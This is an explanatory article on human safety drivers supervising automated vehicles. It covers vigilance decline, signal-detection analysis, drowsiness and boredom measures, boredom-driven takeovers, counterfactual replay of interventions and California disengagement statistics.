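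Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton applied the same idea to automated driving in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. The car could not detect vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections, so participants watched for them and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. The 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They also tended to react more slowly.

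Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a larger experiment that the team then ran with 60 drivers. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road and passed a stopped vehicle every 2 or 4 seconds, each visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 was dangerous because its front end stuck 38 centimetres into the lane. The drivers' detection rate for these dangerous vehicles fell after the first ten minutes but did not clearly change after that.

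The participants had handed over their phones and watches, so the kind of distraction that preceded the Tempe crash cannot explain the decline. But their task was very different from a safety driver's. A hazard came every 38 or 75 seconds on average, and participants had to judge a small difference in position at a glance, then press a button rather than take control. The 30% figure is therefore good evidence that monitoring can get worse quickly, but not of how many software failures a professional would miss.

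This gap between experiments and driving is common. Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, compared 69 tasks from driving research with 18 features of classic vigilance experiments, such as rare signals and a long session. Tasks that used normal driving events and responses shared only 36% of the features on average. Studies reported how often the signals occurred for only 21% of these tasks, so it is hard to tell how rare the events were.

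### Why misses alone are not enough

A driver who misses more hazards late in a drive may have become worse at telling hazards from harmless events, or may tell them apart as well as before but require stronger evidence before responding. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by comparing the hit rate *H*, the share of hazards the driver reports, with the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of harmless events the driver reports as hazards.

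The standard formulas are

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(95%) is 1.645 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. A driver with higher sensitivity is better at telling the two kinds of event apart, and a driver with a higher criterion is more reluctant to respond to either.

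Suppose a driver's hits fall from 95% to 80% during a drive, while false alarms fall from 5% to 2%. Sensitivity falls from 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 to 0.842 + 2.054 = 2.90, and the criterion rises from 0 to 0.61. The higher criterion has the larger effect on hits. It alone would have cut them to 85%, while the lower sensitivity alone would have cut them only to 93%.

The same fall in hits could have come from quite different changes:

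| Case | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| Sensitivity falls, criterion unchanged | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Criterion rises, sensitivity unchanged | 80% | 0.7% | 3.29 | 0.80 |
| Both change, as in the example | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Driver ignores 16% of events but is otherwise unchanged | 80% | 4.2% | 2.57 | 0.44 |

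An engineer who knew only that the driver now misses 20% of hazards could not tell these cases apart. The last case is hard to identify even when false alarms are also counted. A driver who occasionally tunes out completely makes fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, and the formulas treat this as a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance to respond. Klein and Feltmate (2025) warn in *The vigilance decrement* that such lapses of attention are difficult to distinguish from the other two causes.

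Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when one pair attributed it to a stricter criterion and another pair to lower sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to favour sensitivity, which fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Hemmerich and colleagues describe more recent studies that question this and that estimated lapses separately. One found that a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and lapses all contributed, but later studies using the same approach found robust evidence only for the stricter criterion and lapses.

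Part of the difficulty is that people in these experiments make few false alarms, so a few extra by chance have a large effect on the estimates. In the slower version of Greenlee and colleagues' second experiment, drivers passed 142 safe vehicles in each ten-minute period. One false alarm gives a *z* of −2.46 and three give −2.03, so two extra button presses would change a driver's estimated sensitivity by more than the whole decline in the worked example.

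Becoming more reluctant to respond can also be sensible. If a share *p* of events are hazards and the driver wants to make as few errors as possible, the ideal criterion is ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′, which rises as hazards become rarer. In Greenlee and colleagues' second experiment, 10% of the vehicles were dangerous in the practice drive but only about 5% in the main one, so drivers who noticed the difference should have responded less readily. That could explain some of the shift in their criterion, but not the measured fall in sensitivity.

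The same formula can be applied to a safety driver with a sensitivity of 3.29 who meets one hazard in every 1,000 events. A driver who minimised the total number of errors would set the criterion at 2.10 and catch only about 32% of the hazards. A driver who considered a miss about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm would set it near 0 and catch 95%, but would make about 50 unneeded interventions for each real hazard. A developer therefore needs to know which errors its drivers are trying to avoid before it can judge whether they have become inattentive.

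### Too little to do, or too much?

Researchers disagree about why performance declines. According to underload theories, a monotonous task provides too little stimulation, so the driver becomes less alert or starts thinking about something else. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) takes this view of highway driving with partial automation. According to resource theories, watching for rare events is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than they recover. An underloaded driver might need more to do, whereas a depleted one would need an easier task or a rest.

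One way to separate the theories is to make the watching harder, which should shrink the decline over time if underload causes it and steepen the decline if depletion does. Greenlee and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by varying how often stopped vehicles appeared and whether drivers could predict which side of the road they would be on. Drivers detected fewer hazards when vehicles appeared more often or on an unpredictable side, and they rated the work as demanding and stressful. Greenlee and colleagues concluded that overload was the likely cause.

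The result does not fully support that conclusion. Under either theory, a harder task should produce more misses from the first minute, so only the change over time can distinguish them. Detection fell by 6% in the easiest version and by 20% in the hardest, which fits depletion, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 15 people in each group.

In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen instead gave some drivers a second task. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute video from a simulated automated car and pressed a key whenever an oncoming vehicle crossed the centre line. Of 1,350 vehicles, 68 did. One group had no other task. A second heard eight yes-or-no general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph.

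Across all groups, the hit rate fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the hazards to 93.8% in the last, so the miss rate rose nearly fivefold, from 1.3% to 6.2%. Average response time rose by about 90 milliseconds. Mishler and Chen found that sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter.

Drivers who heard the general-knowledge questions missed 2.0% of hazards overall, compared with about 5.5% in each of the other groups, although they did not respond significantly faster. This result fits poorly with a simple depletion theory, in which extra work should make drivers worse, and with a simple underload theory, in which the questions about the road should also have helped. Mishler and Chen suggest that both processes matter. On their account, any question made drivers more alert, but those about the road also required them to look away from oncoming traffic, which cancelled the benefit.

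That explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. The questions may have worked as short interruptions rather than extra mental work, since drivers heard only one every five or six minutes. Mackworth's telephone call supports this possibility. Klein and Feltmate class the call as an interruption and note that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A single message could hardly have restored exhausted mental resources, although it might have persuaded tired people to try harder.

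### Eyelids, self-ratings and observers

Staged hazards are impractical during a real shift, so developers rely on signs that a driver is becoming less alert. The most common camera measure is PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure. It is usually the share of time, over a minute or more, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. Slow closures raise it much more than ordinary blinks do.

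PERCLOS works best for measuring sleepiness. In laboratory studies of people kept awake for long periods, it rises along with lapses on reaction-time tests. How much it responds to a single eye closure depends on the averaging period. If a driver's eyes close for 3 seconds, PERCLOS rises by 5 percentage points when averaged over one minute but by only 1 point when averaged over five. A car at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in those 3 seconds. A shorter period would catch the closure sooner but give more false alarms, for example when a driver looks down and the eyelids drop.

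Drivers use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale to rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and fighting sleep). It is cheap and quick, and drivers can answer aloud while they keep watching the road. But being asked may briefly rouse them, and their vigilance can fall before they feel sleepy. Safety drivers may also hesitate to give a high rating if it could end their shift or worry their employer.

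Trained observers can rate drowsiness from video instead. In an experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues, raters watched one minute in every five of each driver's behaviour, looking for slow blinks, yawns, nodding and face-rubbing. Their ratings matched the drivers' own 9-point ratings well, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles*. The agreement suggests that both methods detect sleepiness, but not that either predicts whether a driver will notice a hazard. Observers who rate only one minute in five would also miss most brief episodes.

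The experiment used 60 drivers in a simulator, half driving manually and half with automation. Among drivers who had slept 5 hours or less, half of those using automation were moderately fatigued after 20 minutes, while the manual drivers took 45 to 50 minutes to reach that level. Among drivers who had slept about 8 hours, those using automation reached medium to high fatigue within 35 minutes, while the manual drivers showed almost no signs of fatigue in an hour.

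### Reaction-time probes

The psychomotor vigilance task measures alertness more directly. A person responds as fast as possible to a signal that appears at irregular intervals, usually for up to 10 minutes. Researchers count responses slower than half a second as lapses. Klein and Feltmate report that even a 3-minute version detects sleep loss, and people barely improve with practice, so a company could repeat the test often.

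The test requires the driver's full attention, so drivers have to take it before a shift or during a break. A tired driver may concentrate for 3 minutes and then lose focus during the next hour. The test also measures how quickly someone responds to an obvious signal, while recognising that a car has failed to slow down requires judgement as well as alertness.

Researchers can run a detection response task during the drive. In *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), a small motor taped to the driver's arm vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a switch against the steering wheel. Slower presses indicate that the driver has less attention to spare, but researchers can't tell from them whether the cause is a heavy mental workload or drowsiness. Answering about 900 signals an hour may also relieve some of the monotony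 that the researchers are trying to study.

### Heart and brain signals

Heart signals could help show whether slow responses come from too much demand or too little. Heart rate tends to rise with arousal. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, tends to fall as mental demand rises. Lohani and colleagues measured heart-rate variability as the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD). For example, if the intervals between beats are 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the successive differences are 40, −30 and 40 milliseconds. The RMSSD is the square root of the average of their squares, about 37 milliseconds.

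Before their experiment, Lohani and colleagues set out what each state should look like:

| Driver's state | Heart rate | RMSSD | Probe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High arousal and high demand, such as stress | Higher | Lower | Slower |
| Low arousal and low demand, such as drowsiness | Lower | Higher | Slower |

They then tested 71 people in four partially automated car models on real highways in Utah. Each person drove the same roads with and without the automation, in sessions of about 20 minutes. Heart rate, RMSSD and probe response times did not differ significantly between the two, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured the conclusion that there was no difference. Time on task did not explain a significant amount of variation either.

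This is important evidence against the idea that partial automation immediately makes drivers drowsy or overloaded. It applies less to a long shift, because the participants were new to the technology, had slept at least 6 hours, rested between sessions, and had a researcher beside them and the vibrations to respond to. Later measurements in the same four models, divided into eight consecutive periods, showed response times worsening over time, and more so with automation than without it. The evidence from real roads is mixed.

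Researchers also use electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. They often measure its strength in the alpha and theta frequency bands, which tends to increase with drowsiness. Lohani and colleagues' earlier pilot study of 28 drivers found no difference in either band between manual and partially automated driving.

Researchers can also average the brain's response to many repetitions of a sound or image. A weaker response may mean that the person is paying less attention to the sound or image. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used this method and found signs of reduced attention in drives lasting only minutes. Fatigue is unlikely to explain such an early change, which suggests that drivers pay less attention when the task is undemanding.

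*Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* reports good to excellent reliability for five behavioural, heart and brain measures on real highways. The measurements were consistent, but this does not establish that a change in any of them predicts a missed hazard. Electrodes are also easier to use in a week-long study than on every shift.

### Why a bored driver can pass a drowsiness test

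Boredom and drowsiness often occur together, but a driver can be bored without being drowsy. For example, a safety driver who slept for eight hours and is now an hour into a quiet test route might have wide-open eyes, low PERCLOS and a self-rated sleepiness of 2 or 3 out of 9. The driver would also do well on a short reaction-time test, partly because the test would relieve the boredom. Yet the same driver might be planning the weekend, glancing around for something to look at and wondering whether to take over just to have something to do.

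Every drowsiness measure in this example is correct, because the driver is not drowsy, but a company that used only those measures would wrongly conclude that the driver was fit to supervise. Heart rate could also mislead the company, since a restless driver may not have the low arousal that Lohani and colleagues associate with boredom. A gaze camera might detect the driver's glances around the car but not the daydreaming.

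Measuring boredom itself requires asking drivers about it. The Multidimensional State Boredom Scale has 29 statements about how a person feels at the moment. It scores restlessness separately from low energy, so it can distinguish an agitated bored driver from a lethargic one. It also covers wandering attention and the feeling that time is passing slowly. The older Boredom Proneness Scale measures how easily someone gets bored in general. It might help identify people who would find the job difficult, but it doesn't measure how they feel during a particular drive.

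A driver cannot complete a 29-item questionnaire while supervising a car, and reading it would interrupt the boredom it is supposed to measure. Answering after the drive relies on memory. Employees may also not want to admit that their work is tedious, especially if they know the company is looking for inattentive drivers. Asking a single question aloud at intervals would be less disruptive, but it would be less precise and could itself make the drive less boring.

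Some vigilance experiments use broader questionnaires instead. Mishler and Chen asked participants about engagement, distress and worry before and after the drive. Engagement fell by 0.73 standard deviations on average and distress rose by 0.44, while worry hardly changed. Low engagement is part of boredom, but these results do not show when engagement began to fall or whether the least engaged drivers missed the most hazards. An operator who finds monitoring dull and stressful may also fail to recognise the feeling as boredom.

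### Whether performance keeps falling

Hemmerich and colleagues found that most research shows vigilance declining steeply at first, then levelling off or declining more slowly. Mackworth's participants got worse mainly in the first half hour, and Greenlee and colleagues' second group declined after the first ten minutes. In Mishler and Chen's study, hit rates in successive quarters were 98.7%, 96.6%, 93.4% and 93.8%.

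The measured decline in vigilance therefore depends on which periods are compared. A company that compared drivers' second hour with their third might find no difference and conclude that drivers stay vigilant, even though most of the decline had happened in the first half hour. Comparing the entire shift with the first few minutes would show a much larger decline in the same drivers.

Results from studies of takeover requests are even less regular. In *Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024), 51 students watched a film in a simulated Level 3 car for 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes. The car then asked them to take over, and they had 8.3 seconds to avoid an obstacle. The 15-minute group seemed safest overall, and performance did not get steadily worse with longer automated periods. Everyone repeated the same drive after a break, and performance changed substantially as they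 adapted to the task.

Each group had only 12 or 13 people, so the apparent advantage of 15 minutes may be due to chance. The film may also have affected the results, because some scenes may have held people's attention more than others. The participants were not supervising the car, so the study provides little evidence about vigilance. Portron and colleagues summarise earlier studies that did find effects of duration. One found slower responses after 20 minutes of automation but no change in braking or time-to-collision, and another found slower responses and sharper manoeuvres after 60 minutes than after 10.

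Google's 2012–2013 employee trial is closer to a safety driver's work, because its participants had to supervise the car on real freeways. Favaro and colleagues report more incautious behaviour in sessions over 30 minutes than in those under 15 (66% against 11%). They also report that participants had microsleeps and took their hands off the wheel for long periods. The effects were evident within two weeks of continued use.

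Those two weeks suggest a second process, automation complacency, alongside the vigilance decrement. A rest can restore a tired driver's performance, but the driver will still remember that the car has coped well every day so far. If complacency was building up, participants would have started each session less carefully than the last, whereas if fatigue was the main problem, they would have started each session carefully and deteriorated during it. Percentages for whole sessions can't separate these patterns, but comparing the first 15 minutes of sessions on different days, and then early and late minutes within the same session, would.

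## Interventions made out of boredom

In a boredom-driven intervention, a safety driver takes control mainly for stimulation rather than because of anything the car is doing. This will usually be an unneeded intervention, meaning that the automation would have handled the situation safely. But drivers also make unneeded interventions for many other reasons, so counting them does not measure boredom.

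### Boredom and other motives

| Main motive | Example | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Steering along an empty road to break up a dull shift | Quiet scenes; more takeovers when the driver reports boredom |
| Precaution | Braking because a cyclist might pull out | A possible hazard in view |
| Distrust | Taking over at every roundabout after the car mishandled one | The same place or manoeuvre each time |
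| Discomfort | Slowing down because the car corners too fast for the driver's taste | Harsh or close manoeuvres just before |
| Courtesy | Pulling away because the car is holding up traffic | Other people waiting or following closely |
| Haste | Overtaking a slow lorry when running late | Higher speed after the takeover |
| Accidental input | Turning the wheel too far while resting a hand on it | A brief input, then a quick return to automation |

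A driver's reason for intervening does not determine whether the intervention was needed. A driver who takes the wheel out of boredom may happen to do so a second before the software fails, when an intervention is needed. Braking for a cyclist who might pull out is reasonable, even if the cyclist then stays put and the braking turns out to be unnecessary.

Drivers can also take over for mixed reasons. A bored driver might brake for a distant cyclist when they would normally have let the car respond. One way to judge whether boredom caused the takeover is to ask whether the driver would have intervened in the same scene on a more interesting drive. Nobody can observe this directly for a single takeover, so boredom is easier to detect as a pattern across many takeovers.

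### A suggestion from a handover experiment

Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, suggested that as automated cars become more capable in the future, drivers "might very well fight boredom by taking over spontaneously". The researchers did not measure boredom, and none of their participants took over spontaneously.

Sixteen people used a desktop driving simulator. In each of 12 trials, the car drove itself for five minutes while the participant searched for upward-pointing arrows on a laptop. In some trials, a recorded voice then asked them to take over. In the "driver-initiated" trials, the experimenters told them to take over unprompted after 280 searches, and the laptop showed how many were left. The experimenters therefore set the schedule for these takeovers, and the search task kept participants busy until then.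 Participants took over only the steering, while cruise control still controlled the speed.

In the driver-initiated trials, participants requested control an average of 9.5 seconds after they stopped searching, compared with 5.0 seconds after the voice request. They also held the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button. Neither kind of takeover had a deadline. The researchers suggest that people who started the takeover themselves used the extra time to check the traffic and their own readiness.

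In some trials, the car kept steering strongly for several seconds after the participant requested control. Participants who had initiated the takeover then put about 46% more effort into steering than those responding to a voice request. The difference was small and not significant when the car steered weakly or not at all. People who choose to take the wheel probably expect to be in charge, so a gradual handover that helps drivers after a takeover request may force those who took over because they wanted to drive to fight the car's steering.

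Choosing when to take over did not make participants clearly readier for traffic. When Maggi and colleagues asked them to change lanes with another car in the blind spot, it made no significant difference who had initiated the takeover. The time since the handover request mattered more, with participants crashing half as often after 15 seconds as after 2. The single screen did not show the blind spot, so these crash rates would not carry over to a real car.

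In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) also separated 304 takeovers by 104 people into those the driver started and those the system required. Experience with automated vehicles made the driver-initiated takeovers feel less demanding but had no significant effect on the required ones. As in the Leeds experiment by Maggi and colleagues, the categories record who started each takeover but not why.

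### What drivers say and do

Some drivers take control for stimulation. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both Level 2 systems. One reason users gave for disengaging the automation was that they enjoyed driving manually. One owner switched Autopilot off at traffic lights "if I want to have a little bit of fun" by accelerating hard. Others took over on mountain roads or winding highways.

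These owners took over because they enjoyed driving a particular stretch of road, whereas a bored safety driver would take over to relieve a dull one, so the two groups' takeovers could happen in quite different places.

Most of the reasons owners gave for taking over were unrelated to enjoyment. They were late, did not trust the car in an unfamiliar area, had a nervous passenger or worried about annoying the driver behind. Some were embarrassed by the car's behavior. Others switched the automation off by accident, by turning the wheel too firmly when the car prompted them to show that their hands were on it.

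A few owners avoided Full Self-Driving Beta when they were tired because supervising it was harder work than driving. Being overtaxed is nearly the opposite of being bored, but either might produce the same vehicle log, in which a driver takes over late in the day on a clear road with nothing wrong.

The researchers' list of reasons for intervening has no category for boredom. This is only weak evidence that drivers never intervene out of boredom, because the list includes only reasons that came up at least five times. Some owners also had to intervene too often to get bored. One had never gone much more than a kilometre without having to do something.

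Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) reduced the memory problem in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* by having drivers record a voice note after each intervention. Their 17 participants, all recruited within Porsche, commuted for a week with a Level 1 assistant that controlled speed while they steered. They intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

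With each driver weighted equally, 54% of the interventions reflected personal preference, such as wanting to take a roundabout faster. Another 28% responded to traffic that the assistant could not handle, 12% corrected sensor or map errors, and about 2% were unintentional. The most common preference was for a different speed on a straight road. Drivers usually made this change by adjusting the set speed, which does not transfer control, so many of the 3,335 interventions were not takeovers.

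This study also has no boredom category, but some interventions made out of boredom could be counted as personal preference. A driver who accelerates through a bend for excitement would probably say they wanted a higher speed. Still, people who are steering, intervening every couple of minutes and describing each intervention aloud have little opportunity to get bored.

Five of the 17 drivers made more than half of the interventions to speed up early for a higher speed limit, and six made over 80% of those to slow down later for a lower one. A driver with many unneeded interventions may just have a different driving style from the car's, so a developer trying to detect boredom should compare each driver with their own usual rate.

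In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) studied 16 men in everyday driving. They grouped 214 takeovers from Cadillac's Super Cruise and 525 from Autopilot by how the car moved over the next ten seconds. The largest group, which they called "normal takeovers", included 67% of the Super Cruise takeovers and 62% of the Autopilot ones. In these, the car was travelling at highway speed and its speed and steering hardly changed.

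A boredom-driven takeover on a quiet highway would probably be classed as a normal Autopilot takeover, along with many that had an ordinary purpose. About 40% of the normal Autopilot takeovers came within a minute of a slip road or a smaller road, which suggests that the driver was preparing to leave the highway. Some of the other 195 may have been due to boredom and others to lane changes or roadworks, but the researchers had no statements from the drivers to tell them apart.

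*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reports that turns, lane changes and stops at places such as red lights account for 60% of the clips in the larger ADAS-TO collection. Most takeovers without a hazard are therefore not signs of boredom.

### Evidence from safety drivers

There is little direct evidence about safety drivers. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied professional safety drivers at Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely. The safety drivers sat in the cars while 25 remote drivers, who were still gaining experience, drove more than 14,000 kilometres in Las Vegas. Hans and Adamy used video to classify 183 interventions. In 38%, the remote driver had handled other road users or obstacles badly, and in 22% the car was leaving its lane.

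The study could not have found boredom-driven interventions, because it included only those that followed a remote driver's mistake. The remote drivers also announced what they were about to do, which probably made supervising them more engaging than watching reliable software. Even with the video, the researchers could not tell which mistakes would have become dangerous without the intervention.

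Interventions became much rarer over a remote driver's first 400 kilometres. The remote drivers were presumably improving, but the safety drivers may also have come to trust them more. Intervention counts alone cannot separate these explanations, and the same problem arises when a developer's software seems to improve.

Inattentive supervisors often seem to look for stimulation elsewhere, as the Tempe operator and some participants in Google's employee trial did with their devices. If boredom contributed in those cases, it led to distraction rather than takeovers. A company that bans phones and enforces the ban with a camera might see more boredom-driven interventions, because driving would be one of the few diversions left. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by comparing takeover rates before and after the ban.

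Drone and process-plant operators also spend long periods watching automation in which they rarely have to intervene. Evidence about their boredom would be relevant but hard to apply to safety drivers. A plant operator who adjusts something out of boredom often has time to reverse the change, whereas a safety driver who takes over out of boredom is immediately steering a car in traffic.

### Replaying the scene without the takeover

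A developer can check whether an intervention was needed by using counterfactual replay, which simulates what would have happened if the driver had left the automation on. Engineers load the recorded scene up to the driver's first action, run the same version of the software from there, and check whether the simulated car crashes or comes closer to something than a preset limit allows. They start from the first action rather than the logged disengagement because the driver may already have begun to brake or steer by the time the disengagement is logged.

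The developer needs its own software to do this. The ADAS-TO researchers, for example, had no access to the internal decisions of the manufacturers' systems.

Replay can go wrong even with the right software:

- **Other people react.** If the safety driver braked, the car behind probably braked too. In a replay where the test car keeps going, that recorded braking no longer makes sense. Engineers have to model what the other driver would have done, and the answer may depend on the model.
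- **The log may omit the hazard.** If the software never detected a pedestrian and the replay uses only its list of detected objects, the simulated car drives through an empty space and the intervention looks unneeded. Replaying the raw camera and lidar data avoids part of this problem.
- **Small differences grow.** A slight change in timing or tyre grip may decide whether the car stops in time, so engineers should run each scene many times.
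- **The replay may stop too early.** A car that has entered the wrong lane may be safe for ten seconds and in trouble after thirty.

Repeating the simulation gives a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. Suppose the simulated car hits a pedestrian in 3 of 100 runs. The automation would probably have avoided the pedestrian, but no sensible supervisor would accept a 3% chance of hitting someone. The developer therefore has to choose a risk threshold before labelling interventions, and should keep an "uncertain" label for scenes where the result depends on the simulation's assumptions.

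A replay also gives the engineers information the driver did not have. If the car brakes late but in time in the replay, the driver's intervention was unneeded, even though waiting to find out could have used up the time budget. Reviewers can add a second label to each intervention for whether an attentive driver could reasonably have made it. They should watch the video only up to the takeover, so they do not learn how the scene ended.

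Researchers need to record a driver's motive for taking over separately, preferably by asking the driver soon afterwards. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes a tablet application that shows a short survey whenever the automation disengages. The choices include a safety issue, an "intended and safe" takeover, an accident and a test of the disengagement system. The survey is quick to answer, but "intended and safe" would cover both a bored driver and one who has reached the end of the route. Adding the option "I wanted to drive for a while" would separate them, if drivers could choose it without being punished.

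Video is a poor substitute for asking drivers why they intervened, because a motive is harder to see than events such as turns and lane changes. Even for those events, the relabelling of ADAS-TO clips gave a kappa of only 0.53 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

### Precision and recall

Once each intervention has a label, precision and recall summarise the driver's decisions. Precision is the share of interventions that were needed. Recall is the share of situations needing intervention in which the driver intervened successfully.

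Suppose a driver intervenes 40 times in a month. Replay shows that 10 of these interventions were needed, and all 10 worked. A search of the full recordings finds two more situations in which the driver should have intervened but didn't.

| | Driver intervened | Driver did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention needed | 10 | 2 |
| Intervention not needed | 30 | All other driving |

Precision is 10/40, or 25%. Recall is 10/12, or 83%, so the miss probability is 17%. The developer can calculate precision from takeovers and replays alone, but recall requires a search through all the driving in which nobody intervened. Recall is also very uncertain because only 12 interventions were needed. If these were independent events, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 98%.

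The 25% precision does not show that the driver was bored. The cautious driver in the earlier signal-detection example, who made about 50 unneeded interventions for each real hazard, would have a precision of about 2% without being bored. A company that rewarded high precision would encourage its drivers to wait longer before acting.

Removing boredom-driven interventions could raise precision while making safety worse. Suppose 12 of the 30 unneeded interventions came from boredom and the company persuades the driver to stop making them. If nothing else changes, precision rises from 10/40 (25%) to 10/28 (36%) and recall stays at 10/12 (83%). If the driver also becomes less engaged and misses one more failure, precision still rises, to 9/27 (33%), but recall falls to 9/12 (75%).

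Errors in the replay also distort precision. If 10 of 40 interventions were needed and the replay mislabels one in ten of each kind, it labels 9 of the needed ones and 3 of the unneeded ones as needed. Measured precision is then 12/40, or 30%, which is close to the true 25%, but one real failure is missing from the list that engineers will investigate.

### Testing whether boredom is the cause

If boredom causes some of the unneeded interventions, they should become more frequent when the drive is monotonous, when the driver has been supervising for longer and when the driver reports being bored. The developer has to count them per hour of automated driving. A common statistical model for such counts is

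expected unneeded interventions = hours × exp(*a* + *b* × boredom + *c* × time on task + *d* × monotony),

where *a* is the driver's own baseline. If *b* is 0.2, each extra point of reported boredom raises the rate by a factor of exp(0.2), or about 22%.

The total number of unneeded interventions can mislead, because drivers have less to be cautious about on a quiet road. A driver might make four precautionary interventions in an hour of city traffic, but one precautionary intervention and two out of boredom in an hour on an empty highway. The total would fall from four to three even though boredom-driven interventions rose from zero to two. A better comparison is between similar quiet scenes early and late in a drive, or at high and low boredom.

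Time on task has a similar problem, because boredom may make drivers take over more often as a shift goes on, while complacency or drowsiness may make them take over less. These effects could cancel out, so a flat takeover rate over a shift does not rule out boredom.

An experiment could send some participants around a monotonous circuit and others along a varied route with equally few hazards, let them all take over whenever they liked, and compare how often each group did so. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a useful starting point, a test-track procedure in which participants sat with nothing to do while an automated car drove seven identical three-minute laps of a closed circuit. The procedure was meant to induce passive fatigue, so a study of boredom would also need brief boredom ratings.

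The strongest evidence that boredom causes unneeded interventions would come from relieving the boredom and seeing whether the interventions stop. If a short conversation halved them in quiet scenes without changing how drivers responded to staged failures, boredom would be a likely cause, because a conversation should not remove a driver's distrust of the software.

### Costs and possible benefits

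When a safety driver takes over out of boredom, the car faces the ordinary risks of manual driving plus the risks of switching control to the driver and back. Maggi and colleagues cite studies in which drivers needed up to 15 seconds to stabilise the car's path after taking over. How much these risks matter depends on the software, since a careful human may still be safer than an early prototype.

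Frequent switching also makes confusion about who is driving more likely. A takeover may transfer only part of the task. In the Leeds simulator, cruise control stayed on after participants took the steering, and the automation came back on by itself when they let go of the wheel. A driver used to that arrangement could let go in another car and leave nobody steering.

Boredom-driven interventions also make the test less informative. Once the driver takes over, engineers can't see how the software would have handled the scene, and they may spend time investigating a fault that did not exist. These interventions do more harm if the developer uses interventions to improve the software. Schwager and colleagues propose using drivers' interventions as feedback for driver assistance, on the reasonable assumption that people intervene when they dislike what the car is doing. An intervention made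 out of boredom doesn't fit that assumption and could teach the software to avoid good driving.

Despite these drawbacks, a few minutes of driving might restore the driver's attention. Breaks and brief interruptions have improved detection in vigilance experiments, and driving could work the same way. But none of the studies of driver-initiated takeovers described here measured whether people supervised better after handing control back.

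If failures needing human action occur at a rate λ per hour, and a takeover lowers the driver's probability of missing one by Δ*m* for the next *T* hours, the takeover prevents roughly λ*T*Δ*m* missed failures on average. Suppose the software fails in this way once every 100 hours and a takeover cuts the miss probability from 17% to 12% for half an hour. Each takeover then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00025 missed failures, or one for every 4,000 takeovers. Taking over is worthwhile only if it causes equally serious trouble less than once in 4,000 takeovers.

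With software that fails once an hour, the same improvement would prevent one missed failure for every 40 takeovers. But a driver who has to handle a failure every hour is less likely to be bored. Taking over out of boredom therefore improves safety least when the software is reliable, which is also when drivers are most likely to be bored.

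## What reported disengagements can and cannot show

Only a developer can replay its software or search its recordings for failures that nobody caught, so outsiders have had to rely largely on what companies report to regulators. From 2014, the main public source was the annual disengagement reports that California required from companies testing automated vehicles on its roads.

### How disengagements became a public score

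California's Department of Motor Vehicles counted a disengagement when the technology failed or when the driver needed to take control for safety reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars aren’t ready yet* (2016). Dinges and Durisek (2019) explain in *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* that early reports also had to include how long the driver took to take over.

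The first reports covered September 2014 to November 2015. Google, whose project later became Waymo, drove 92% of the 460,097 automated miles and reported 341 disengagements, or one per 1,244 miles. Mercedes-Benz reported 1,024 disengagements in 1,739 miles, or one per 1.7 miles. Tesla reported no disengagements and supplied no other data.

Dividing miles by disengagements gives a simple score, which campaigners and journalists soon used. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* cited Waymo's total of 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles as evidence that the cars still needed human drivers. An article that Consumer Watchdog republished a year later put Waymo at the top of a ranking, with one disengagement per 5,595 miles. By 2019 Waymo's figure was one per 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness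 in relation to remote operators*.

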